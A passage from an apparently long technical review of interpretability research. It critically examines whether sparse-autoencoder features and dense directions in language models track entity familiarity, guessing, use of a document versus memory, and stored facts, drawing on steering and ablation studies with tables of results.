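An SAE might split one familiarity signal among several features, so Che and Li also tested a "dense" direction that does not depend on an SAE. This direction is the difference between the average hidden state for known names and the average for unknown names, measured at the entity token in layer 15 on names kept out of the test. They did this for Gemma 2 2B and for Llama 3.1 8B, where 400 pairs gave a natural difference of 179 abstentions.

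For a case where they expected success, Che and Li used features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Samuel Marks and colleagues had already labelled SAE features involved in this choice, and Che and Li treated 147 of them, spread over all six layers, as a single set. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms on 232 pairs of sentence openings, with nouns that Marks and colleagues had not used.

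| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two dense directions show opposite patterns. In Llama, giving known names the value from an unknown name produces nearly the usual level of abstention, but removing that value from unknown names changes little, perhaps because other parts of the hidden state carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value eliminates 25 of the 41 extra abstentions, while adding it to known names produces only 11. A direction's ability to cause abstention therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on it, and a researcher who ran only one of the two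 tests would have drawn opposite conclusions about the two models.

The agreement features come close to passing every test. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how such features can work together. In "the dogs that the woman sees", a feature in the first layer appears to mark "dogs" as plural, and a feature in a much later layer, active at "sees", helps select a plural verb.

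This comparison shows that SAE features can pass, but it is uneven. One side has 147 features in six layers and sentences that differ only in number, while the other has a single feature in one layer and questions about quite different people or films.

The scores also depend on how the researcher sets the feature values. For the agreement features, the figures in the table come from adding multiples of the decoder directions. Che and Li also searched for a change to the hidden state that makes the encoder return the requested values almost exactly. With this method, the removal score stayed about the same, but the installation score fell to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. Later layers receive the hidden state, not the encoder's output, so matching the feature values more closely does not guarantee a more natural edit.

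### How a defender of the features might reply

The most natural explanation is that many features each contribute a little. If a dozen features each carried a few per cent of the difference, testing any one of them would give results much like those above. Gemma would still represent familiarity and use it, but the two published features would have no special role. The dense direction in Gemma gives this explanation some support, because removing it had a much larger effect than removing the unknown-name feature's value at the same layer and token, on the same 148 pairs. The support is limited, since the dense direction includes every average difference between the two groups of names, and some of those differences may have nothing to do with familiarity. A better test would treat the highest-ranked name features as a set, as Che and Li did for agreement.

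Another reply, probably the best, is that the paired test changed only one token in one layer. By layer 15, later tokens may already have taken information from the name, and an edit at the name cannot undo that. Similarly, setting the refusal direction at one token to its average value on the answer prompts lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. Abstention also fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from Gemma's weights. Their result and the paired test's can both be right if the direction matters in many places but the feature's value at the name matters little.

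Later layers may also compensate for an edit. Che and Li raise this as a possible reason for the low removal score in Llama. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied compensation in four chat models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons with a large effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 units in later layers contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

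E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value and −1 when it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. "Own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core neuron. γ was negative for 52 of the units. These units counteract the core neuron even without an edit, and they do so less as its signal weakens. Later layers therefore appear to repair the damage partly because these units were already counteracting the core neuron before any edit.

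The straight lines hold for values in the natural range, so small edits don't avoid the problem. However, even with all these opposing units in place, giving the core neurons their opposite values removed between 53 and 57 per cent of the model's total effect on the verdict, so this kind of opposition need not hide a component that matters. To explain why removing the unknown-name feature's value changed only 3 of 41 responses, compensation would have to be much stronger for abstention than Ahmad and colleagues found it to be for judging statements.

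### Detecting unknown names without acting on them

Other studies from 2026 also found that a model can detect an unknown name without abstaining. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe on the hidden state separated the two groups perfectly. A Gemma Scope feature in layer 22 fired on 88 per cent of the invented items and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model abstained. So not every detector of unknown names has the strong steering effect of Ferrando and colleagues' feature.

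To see why, they compared a detection direction with an abstention direction. They built both from the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens, using words such as "Unfortunately" for the first and "cannot" for the second. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12. They then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the abstention direction and steered with the result. Abstention rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible inventions. The model wrongly abstained on one of 55 questions about real things.

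This partial fix gives little evidence about the angle. In a preliminary trial with 20 invented and 20 real items, steering gave abstention rates of 80 to 90 per cent at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, compared with 60 per cent without steering. Galeone and colleagues also warn that the cosine does not predict whether a researcher can steer a behaviour.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason before answering. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A probe on the hidden state reached 0.887, but the difference was too small to be reliable in that sample. Steering with the feature did not make the model better at choosing when to decline to answer.

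Switching off 200 features at once did have a clear effect, far larger than switching off 200 random ones. For known names, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to none, so this was not a way of controlling abstention. Vicentino concludes that the edit causes invented answers. Even this is hard to interpret, because a model that starts with only 8 per cent correct answers may not know much about the "known" names. The comparison with random features may also be weak, because most of the random features would have been inactive anyway if they came from the whole dictionary.

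Steering with a dense direction can have a much larger effect. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B in layer 30 with the difference between its average hidden states for well-known Polish athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention about the well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Steering towards "familiar" lowered abstention about the obscure or invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model made up biographies instead. This is control in Che and Li's terms, but Brzezinka steered at every token and acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether the model's own familiarity signal affects whether it abstains.

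The same study also suggests that such a signal can exist without affecting abstention. Probes separated real from invented names in all four model families, but only Gemma-4 ever declined to answer. The largest models in the other three families, Qwen3 and the Polish Bielik and PLLuM, never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4 declined more than half of the questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3 per cent of those about cities. This looks more like caution about people than a response to missing knowledge alone. Whether a model declines questions about unfamiliar names seems to depend heavily on its later training, so a feature could track familiarity well and still explain little about abstention.

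### How much of the signal is spelling

Even the claim of association needs care, because unknown names often look different from known ones. In the Norlandia experiment, the length of the name token's embedding, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83 per cent of the items correctly. A perfect probe score on such names is therefore not strong evidence that the model has checked its knowledge.

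Brzezinka measured this more carefully with 1,200 real Polish names, from very obscure to very famous, and 240 invented ones of similar length in tokens. A classifier given only the letters of each name separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the largest model of each family reached 0.859 to 0.934. The classifier's gain over chance was therefore between two-thirds and four-fifths of the probes' gain. The probes do not necessarily rely on spelling, but only the rest of their gain clearly requires other information.

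Questions have the same problem. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that a classifier based on word counts scores 0.94 on each of two standard collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. The creators of each collection took the answerable questions from existing quiz sets and wrote the unanswerable ones separately, so the wording reveals the label. A probe still separated the questions that the word counts misclassified, but further checks gave conflicting results and left the matter unresolved. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of names written in different scripts, a classifier without access to the model predicted the labels at least as well as a probe did, so the probe could not establish that the model had knowledge it was failing to use.

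This objection applies less to the features in Gemma 2, because Ferrando and colleagues scored them on real names. A spelling-only classifier trained on the same names would still provide a proper baseline for the AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745.

There is good evidence that familiarity matters beyond spelling, at least in the Polish models Bielik and PLLuM. Among real names, their probe scores rose with the number of visits to the person's or place's Wikipedia page, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, compared with 0.11 or less in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. PLLuM's developers took existing models and trained them further on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The spelling of the names did not change, so the increase must come from what the models had learned.

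An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in four Bielik models, using a simple measure of how far MLP activity is concentrated in a few neurons. The measure separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, although all of those names were real. It also separated obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, even though the models should have had almost no information about either group. Brzezinka treats this second result as an upper limit on how much the spelling and plausibility of a name contribute to the separation, since some of the obscure names may also have appeared in the models' training data.

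## Telling a recalled answer from a guess or a reading of the prompt

When a model names Sidney Lumet as the director of *12 Angry Men*, the name may come from its weights, a document in the prompt, or a lucky guess. A feature that distinguished these cases would be more useful than one that fires on familiar names, because a model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy's papers. The features found so far for detecting guesses seem to track the question's topic or difficulty at least as much as the source of the answer. There is better evidence for features that detect answers taken from a document, partly because researchers can change the document and keep the question the same.

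Nobody can observe a guess directly, so the studies of guessing compare right answers with wrong ones. This is an imperfect substitute because some right answers are lucky guesses, and some wrong answers are false claims that the model recalled from its training data.

### A feature for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers in chat models. They used the same players, films, cities and songs as before, but dropped every question the model declined. They read the features at the last token before the answer, where the hidden state may combine information about the whole question, and ranked them by a t-statistic:

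t = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / √(σ²_right/n_right + σ²_wrong/n_wrong)

Here μ is a feature's mean activation on right or wrong answers, σ is the standard deviation of that activation, and n is the number of answers. They compared means instead of counting how often a feature fires because they expected uncertainty to vary by degree, even among right answers. They again favoured the features whose lowest score across the types of name was highest.

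A feature can have a large t-statistic without being useful, because the t-statistic grows with the number of answers. Suppose a feature averages 4 on wrong answers and 3 on right ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The t-statistic has a magnitude of about 3.5 with 100 answers in each group and about 7 with 400. If the activations in each group are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.64 in both cases.

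The best feature in layer 13 of Gemma 2B, an 18-layer chat model from the first Gemma generation, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 on held-out questions. With a threshold tuned on separate data, it had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 72. This score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were wrong, because giving every answer the same label would also score 72 if that label were right 56 per cent of the time. These results exclude the basketball players because the model declined almost all questions about them.

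On web text, the feature activates most strongly on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a patient whose condition the authorities had not disclosed. The tokens it promotes also concern unknown things, so the feature plausibly represents a lack of information. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B.

However, the feature may respond to the kind of question instead of the model's knowledge of a particular film or song. A model usually makes more errors when naming a film's screenwriter than its genre. A feature that fired on all questions about screenwriters would predict errors without distinguishing films the model has learned about from films it hasn't. Checking each type of name separately does not rule this out, because questions about the same type also differ in difficulty.

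### Features for particular errors

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, combined many features into a detector for hallucinations, the usual term for fluent but false answers. They worked with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,072 features. For each layer, they measured how far an answer's feature activations lay from the average for true answers. The distance grew sharply for false answers between layers 23 and 35, so they searched those layers. They then scored each feature by how much it directly favours the wrong answer over the right one:

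C = a × d · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and the two u vectors are the ones the model uses to score the wrong and right tokens. For example, if the activation is 8 and the decoder direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the wrong year's vector and 0.01 with the right year's, C is 8 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.32. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average scores and trained a probe on their activations.

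The main data were 1,800 answers to questions from HaluEval, a collection for testing hallucination detectors. Half of the answers were false, split equally between wrong numbers and wrong names. GPT-4o labelled the answers and people checked the labels. To see whether the detector works on other questions, Chen and colleagues also tested it on 4,000 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection. The table gives the AUROC of their detector and eight others.

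| Method | What it uses | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Entropy | Uncertainty over output tokens | 0.549 | 0.709 |
| Semantic Entropy | Variety of meanings in ten sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| Lexical Similarity | Shared wording in five sampled answers | 0.643 | 0.654 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | Attention patterns in one layer | 0.605 | 0.615 |
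| MHAD | Differences between attention heads | 0.642 | 0.610 |
| SAPLMA | Probe on one layer's hidden state | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | Small network on six layers' hidden states | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | Probe on 100 SAE features | 0.929 | 0.804 |

HalluSAE has a clear lead on HaluEval, but on TriviaQA it is only 0.015 ahead of HaloScope, which uses hidden states without an SAE. That margin is too small to trust, since the paper gives a different TriviaQA score for HalluSAE elsewhere (0.840). The choice of features does seem to matter, because features picked at random from the same layers scored only 0.62 to 0.68 on TriviaQA, depending on the experiment.

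Chen and colleagues also link four individual features to specific kinds of error. One in layer 27 accompanies answers that wrongly give the year 1993, and one in layer 28 accompanies numbers that are slightly off, such as a date four years late. A feature in layer 23 accompanies confusions within a field, such as Edison instead of Tesla, and one in layer 24 accompanies swaps between celebrities, such as Rowling instead of Tolkien.

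These labels are weakly supported. Chen and colleagues picked the four features from their 50 highest-scoring ones partly because the features' strongest examples were hallucinations, so it isn't surprising that nine or ten of the top ten examples for each were false answers. The score is also higher for any feature that promotes the wrong token. A feature that promotes "1993" will score highly whenever 1993 is the wrong answer, but it may fire just as strongly when 1993 is right, in which case it would represent the year rather than an error. Testing it on questions whose correct answer is 1993 would show which it represents.

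Chen and colleagues call the features causal, but their score measures only a feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out any effect through later layers. They leave experiments that change the features to future work.

### How much the question gives away

A detector may do well simply because some questions are harder than others. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, which covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong.

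Most of what a probe on Qwen's hidden state picked up about whether an answer would be correct was also available from the question. The probe was 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent for always predicting "not correct". A classifier without access to the model reached 80.0 per cent using the question's text features, its subject and which of the three groups it belonged to. Among obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best such classifier.

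Kazei then searched all 32,768 features of a Qwen-Scope SAE at the model's last layer for one that marks wrong answers. The feature that best separated wrong answers from correct ones responds to words about winning awards. It fired on 22 per cent of wrong answers and 1 per cent of correct ones, most strongly on questions about Best Picture winners in obscure years, which the model usually got wrong. The next-best features concerned the Nobel Prize, phrases such as "In" followed by a date, and the form of the question. When Kazei compared wrong answers with abstentions instead, the features most associated with wrong answers reflected the format of an attempted answer, and they fired on correct answers too.

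The same search did find a strong feature for abstention, so the method can work. Feature 2191 fired on every abstention and on 49 per cent of wrong answers. On all 30 wrong-answer questions tested, steering with it made the model's most likely first word a typical abstention opener, usually "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about 30 per cent of the full responses were abstentions. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing any hidden state, produced abstentions 37 per cent of the time. The feature seems to control how the response opens, and the opening then shapes the rest.

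This is good evidence that a feature can predict errors by detecting a difficult topic, but it doesn't refute the claim that Gemma 2B has an uncertainty feature. Kazei searched only the last layer, and the SAE was trained on the base model and captured about half of the variation in the chat model's hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues found their feature in a middle layer of a different model.

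The probe's advantage over question-only classifiers depends heavily on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best such classifier by about 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, and by 21 points on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were 4 and 10 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei removed the abstentions, and its probes largely kept their accuracy when moved between question sets, whereas those for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B did not. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's training, which included examples of declining questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Llama may therefore have a more general signal for wrong answers. The obvious next step would be to search its SAE features for that signal, with the same question-only controls.

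### What MoRFI's features track

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) deliberately produced errors to study by fine-tuning models on facts they did not know, which earlier work had shown makes models worse at answering questions about other facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on sets of questions in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the facts were unknown to the original model. Accuracy on other questions fell as this share rose, especially after longer training.

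MoRFI selects features in the middle layer whose average activation steadily rises or falls with the share of unknown facts. To exclude accidental trends, Dimakopoulos and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times and kept a feature only if it passed two trend tests and ranked among the 1,000 largest changes in every resample. They then used each remaining feature to steer the model trained only on unknown facts, and kept the features that raised its accuracy most.

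| Model | Trained on unknown facts | Same model, best feature steered | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering with the best single feature recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy in Llama and Mistral and a fifth in Gemma. For the top features, between 72 and 87 per cent of the newly correct answers were also correct in the model trained on known facts. Steering with control features whose activations had not changed during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy. The gains were nearly as large on held-out questions, so they did not come only from picking the best of several hundred features. Some of the facts evidently remained in the weights but had become harder to retrieve.

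It is less clear that the features represent access to facts. Neuronpedia's examples link two of Llama's top features to places, and the largest gains were on questions about countries of origin, countries and capitals. Steering with a place feature might help simply by making country names more likely, which would turn some wrong answers into correct guesses. Counting how often the steered model wrongly names a common country would test this.

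The direction of steering is also puzzling, because in Llama and Mistral the best result came from suppressing a feature that training on unknown facts had already weakened. If the weakening had caused the errors, suppressing the feature further should have made them worse. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that steering does not return the model to its earlier state or establish that the features are the mechanism of forgetting. These features also do not separate one model's recalled answers from its guesses, because MoRFI selects them by comparing differently trained models.

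### Features for using a document or memory

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then copy an answer from a document or recall one from its weights. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the Llama Scope SAEs to look for features in Llama 3.1 8B that affect which source the model uses.

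They paired questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with either the passage that answers them or an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. They prompted the model to answer from the passage, or to output "Unknown" if it contained nothing relevant. They also asked each question without a passage. An answer counted as memory-based if it was the same with and without the passage and did not appear in the passage. It counted as context-based if it changed when they added the passage and appeared there in full. For example, when asked which company used Saint Helena as an important port, the model might answer "East India Company" from memory, but switch to "Royal Mail Ship" when given an irrelevant passage about a ship of that name.

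Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's separation score between memory-based and context-based answers at the last token of the prompt. They steered with the highest-scoring features on 300 questions in each direction. Many features from early and middle layers turned memory-based answers into context-based ones almost every time. Steering from context to memory worked less well, but still better than steering with random features.

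Moving the model to context counted as a success if the response shared enough words with the passage, even if the answer was wrong. Moving it to memory required the correct answer, on questions that the model could answer without a passage but got wrong when it saw an irrelevant one. The first standard is much easier to meet, particularly as Xin and colleagues chose the best strength for each feature. Still, the difference in results fits the finding in the full title of *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), that copying is easier to induce than recall.

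The labelling leaves room for another explanation of the separation scores. A correct answer could count as memory-based only if the passage did not contain it, while context-based answers could come with passages that either contained or lacked the correct answer. A feature that detects whether the passage is relevant would therefore tend to get a high separation score, even if it had nothing to do with the source of the answer.

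The wording of the requested answer also matters in tests of abstention. Xin and colleagues selected features that made the model output "Unknown" more than 90 per cent of the time, then changed the requested word to "NULL". Features from layer 19 or earlier often still worked, but the success rate for later ones fell to almost zero. One late feature still made the model output "Unknown", and another made it output the word repeatedly. These late features represent a word, which the original test could not distinguish from a decision to abstain.

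The earlier features may act through attention. Xin and colleagues identified four attention heads that copy text from documents. Steering towards context made these heads attend more to the passage and less to the word "Unknown" in the instructions, while steering towards abstention did the opposite. Steering with random features had no significant effect. This suggests the features can influence whether the model reads the passage, but it doesn't show that they normally do.

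### Prompts that contradict the model

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, avoided the problem of relevance by pairing the question in each prompt with a passage that contradicts the answer the model gives from memory. If the question is who directed *12 Angry Men*, the passage might say Billy Wilder. If the model answers "Billy Wilder", it has followed the passage, and if it answers "Sidney Lumet", it has used its memory. Three worked examples before the question show the answer format, but their passages agree with the model's memory, so they do not indicate which source to prefer.

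SpARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, sorts the prompts by which answer the model gave and records the feature activations at the last token. It then ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the model's choice. If a feature fires on 80 of 100 answers from the context and 20 of 100 answers from memory, knowing whether it fired raises the chance of guessing the choice correctly from 50 to 80 per cent. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. A feature with the opposite pattern would get the same score, so SpARE uses the average activations to assign each selected feature to context or memory.

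To make the model use its memory, SpARE weakens the context features and strengthens the memory features:

z⁻ = min(z, z_C)

z⁺ = max(z_M − z, 0)

h_new = h − αD(z⁻) + αD(z⁺)

Here z is a feature's current activation, h is the hidden state, D is the decoder and α is the strength. z_C is the average activation of a context feature when the model follows the passage, and z_M is the average activation of a memory feature when it doesn't. At α = 1, SpARE removes 2 from a context feature with z = 3 and z_C = 2, and adds 1 to a memory feature with z = 0.5 and z_M = 1.5. It adds only enough to bring the memory feature up to z_M, which is much gentler than the steering in most studies of names. Larger values of α can push the feature past z_M.

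SpARE adds its changes to the original hidden state, which preserves the information the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Zhao and colleagues instead edited the SAE activations and replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, accuracy fell to almost zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with two collections of conflict prompts, NQSwap and Macnoise. Without steering, the models gave the memorised answer to 17 to 27 per cent of the questions. ActAdd, a simpler method that adds a direction without using an SAE, raised this from 26.6 to 37.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B on NQSwap. They report that SpARE beat existing methods that edit a model's internal states by 10 per cent, and methods that adjust its output probabilities by 15 per cent. SpARE could also steer models towards the answer in the passage.

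This is the best evidence that SAE features affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. The prompt stays the same, and steering towards memory succeeds only if the model produces the specific memorised answer. Damaging the model's ability to read the passage would not be enough, because the model would still have to recall the answer from its weights.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the features indicate, without steering, whether an answer comes from memory or the passage. Models probably rely on memory more often for facts they have learned well, or when the passage makes an implausible claim. The selected features might respond to how well the fact was learned or how plausible the claim is, and so influence the choice indirectly. Comparing cases where the original facts are equally well learned and the replacements are equally plausible would help separate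 these explanations.

The signal can also be found without an SAE. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes how Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose between context and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that can be used to control the choice.

### Choosing the correct source

A model's memory and its prompt can each be wrong, so making the model rely more on memory can help or harm. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *MemToC*, using 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for its best answer from memory, then gave it a correct or incorrect answer from a software tool. When memory was right and the tool was wrong, four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their correct answers 6.5 to 17.1 per cent of the time. When memory was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool 86.0 to 93.1 per cent of the time.

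After fine-tuning on examples of both cases, Mistral 7B kept 53.4 per cent of its correct answers, up from 10.9 per cent, but followed a correct tool 57.9 per cent of the time, down from 86.0 per cent. Steering every answer towards memory could also make the model follow correct tools less often. Avoiding this would require detecting whether the remembered answer is likely to be right, which the features for guesses have not yet done reliably.

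## Switching off and erasing facts through features

Researchers can also take a fact that a model recalls, switch off some features, and check whether the model still answers correctly. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the most active features lowered the probability of the answer about twice as much as removing neurons did. These features clearly affect the output, but they do not necessarily store the fact. Erasing a fact is a harder test because the model has to lose that fact and keep the others. Ordinary SAE features have mostly done poorly at this, although newer methods do better.

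### Removing the most active features

The facts come from ParaRel, a collection of short statements for a model to complete, such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is" (Russian) and "Yes Minister was originally aired on" (BBC). It covers 38 relations, nearly all phrased in several ways. Chen and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B with SAEs at three sites: the hidden state after attention, the activations inside the MLP, and the hidden state after the MLP.

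For each prompt, they selected every feature whose activation was more than 30 per cent of the strongest activation in any layer. If the strongest feature has an activation of 40, all features above 12 count. They set these features to zero, rebuilt the vector from the remaining ones and put it back into the model. For comparison, they selected neurons with a gradient-based method and set them to zero directly. The effect on the answer is

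ΔProb = (before − after) / before

where "before" and "after" are the probabilities of the correct answer. If ablation lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.12, ΔProb is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. A fall from 0.020 to 0.003 gives the same value, so a high ΔProb does not mean that the model knew the fact well.

They also scored how easy each feature or neuron is to interpret. They gave GPT-4o mini the three facts that activated the feature or neuron most strongly and asked it to predict the activation on six others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

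| What the researchers removed | ΔProb, 2B | ΔProb, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features inside the MLP | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In both models, removing features after the MLP had about 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. Removing only the most active feature gave a ΔProb of about 0.6, roughly three times the figure for a single neuron.

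Chen and colleagues also compared SAEs with two older ways of dividing up MLP activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In the 2B model, ΔProb was 0.73 for SAE features, 0.58 for ICA, 0.45 for PCA and 0.05 for random directions. The order was the same in the 9B model.

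### Why a large drop is weak evidence

A strongly active feature may represent grammar or topic instead of the fact. The answer to the prompt about Ingushetia should be a language, so a feature that makes all language names more likely would probably be very active at the prompt's last token. Removing that feature would make "Russian" less likely even if it did not encode the link between Ingushetia and Russian. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features of this kind for capitals, and suppressing them made the model stop naming capitals altogether.

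The selection rule makes this more likely because it considers only how strongly a feature fires. Hidden states also tend to have larger norms in later layers, so a single threshold for the whole model probably favours late features, which are close to the output. A useful check would be to ablate the features chosen for Ingushetia while asking about the official language of another republic. If the probability of that answer fell just as much, the features would not be specific to the fact.

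Another problem is that ΔProb compares the normal model with a model running on a rebuilt vector, so it includes the damage from rebuilding. Suppose rebuilding alone lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, and ablation then lowers it to 0.12. ΔProb is 0.85, but ablation has removed only 76 per cent of the probability left after rebuilding. Zeroing a neuron involves no rebuilding, so comparing features with neurons on ΔProb unfairly favours features.

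Reconstruction error may also explain part of the SAEs' lead over PCA. Chen and colleagues kept enough principal components to account for 95 per cent of the variance. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured only about 70 per cent for a Gemma Scope SAE on an MLP output in Gemma 2 2B. If the SAEs in Chen and colleagues' study were similarly lossy, reconstruction alone would have lowered the answer's probability more with SAEs than with PCA. The low score for random directions doesn't rule this out, because a full set of orthogonal directions reconstructs a vector exactly.

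The damage may be even larger because the paper's reconstruction formula uses the transposed encoder matrix where an SAE would normally use its decoder. The two can differ considerably in Gemma Scope SAEs, as they do for the unknown-name feature. It is also unclear which SAEs produced the results. Chen and colleagues say they used Gemma Scope, but their dictionary for the 2B model has 36,864 features, which is not a Gemma Scope size, and they list settings for training their own SAEs.

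Even with a perfect SAE, comparing neurons with features from the hidden state after an MLP would be unequal, because that state contains what all earlier layers have added, whereas each neuron adds only a small amount. Features inside the MLP are the fairer comparison, and they still had over 1.6 times the effect of neurons in both models. Some of that difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain until someone subtracts the damage caused by the SAE's reconstruction.

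### Relations or single facts?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features respond selectively to the facts associated with them. They chose five relations, including official languages, employers and record labels, and identified the features associated with these facts. They then assembled sets of 2,591 facts, with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each set drawn from the five relations and the rest from others.

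The average activation of the features rose with the share of related facts in the set, and their activations in the different sets formed clearly separate distributions. The neurons were active even when the set contained no related facts, and their average activation changed little between shares of 60 and 100 per cent.

Some of this rise follows from the design of the test. If a feature averages 10 on the chosen relations and 1 on other facts, its average over a mixed set must climb from 1 to 10 as the share of chosen relations grows. Chen and colleagues had picked the features for their association with these relations, so such a difference was likely from the start. Neurons were also selective, but less so than features. In the 2B model, activations in the 0 and 100 per cent sets differed by 6.9 standard deviations for neurons and 11.4 for features.

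A feature that fires on every question about official languages would pass this test without containing any information about Ingushetia. Chen and colleagues avoided testing single facts because each one activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance. A researcher could get around this by selecting features using one of ParaRel's wordings of a fact, then checking whether they also fire on its other wordings but not on other facts of the same relation.

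### A stronger case for neurons

Ye and colleagues question whether SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons. Like a feature, a neuron has an activation and a fixed output vector, so they tested neurons in the same way as SAEs and transcoders. In one version, they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token.

The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. For the automatic score, a language model described a feature or neuron and used the description to predict where it would fire. One of the researchers also judged 50 of each kind without knowing where they came from, and counted those that responded to a concept rather than to a particular word or to nothing recognisable.

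| Method | Automatic score | Share of variance explained | Conceptual, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 70% | 9 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 64% | 11 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 100% | 8 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 16% | 9 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 100% | Not rated |

Neurons with random weights reach an automatic score of 0.679, so much of the score does not reflect what the model has learned. SAE features score 0.10 above that baseline, the ten most active neurons 0.09, and all neurons only 0.03. The most active neurons are therefore almost as easy to describe as SAE features, but they account for just 16 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output.

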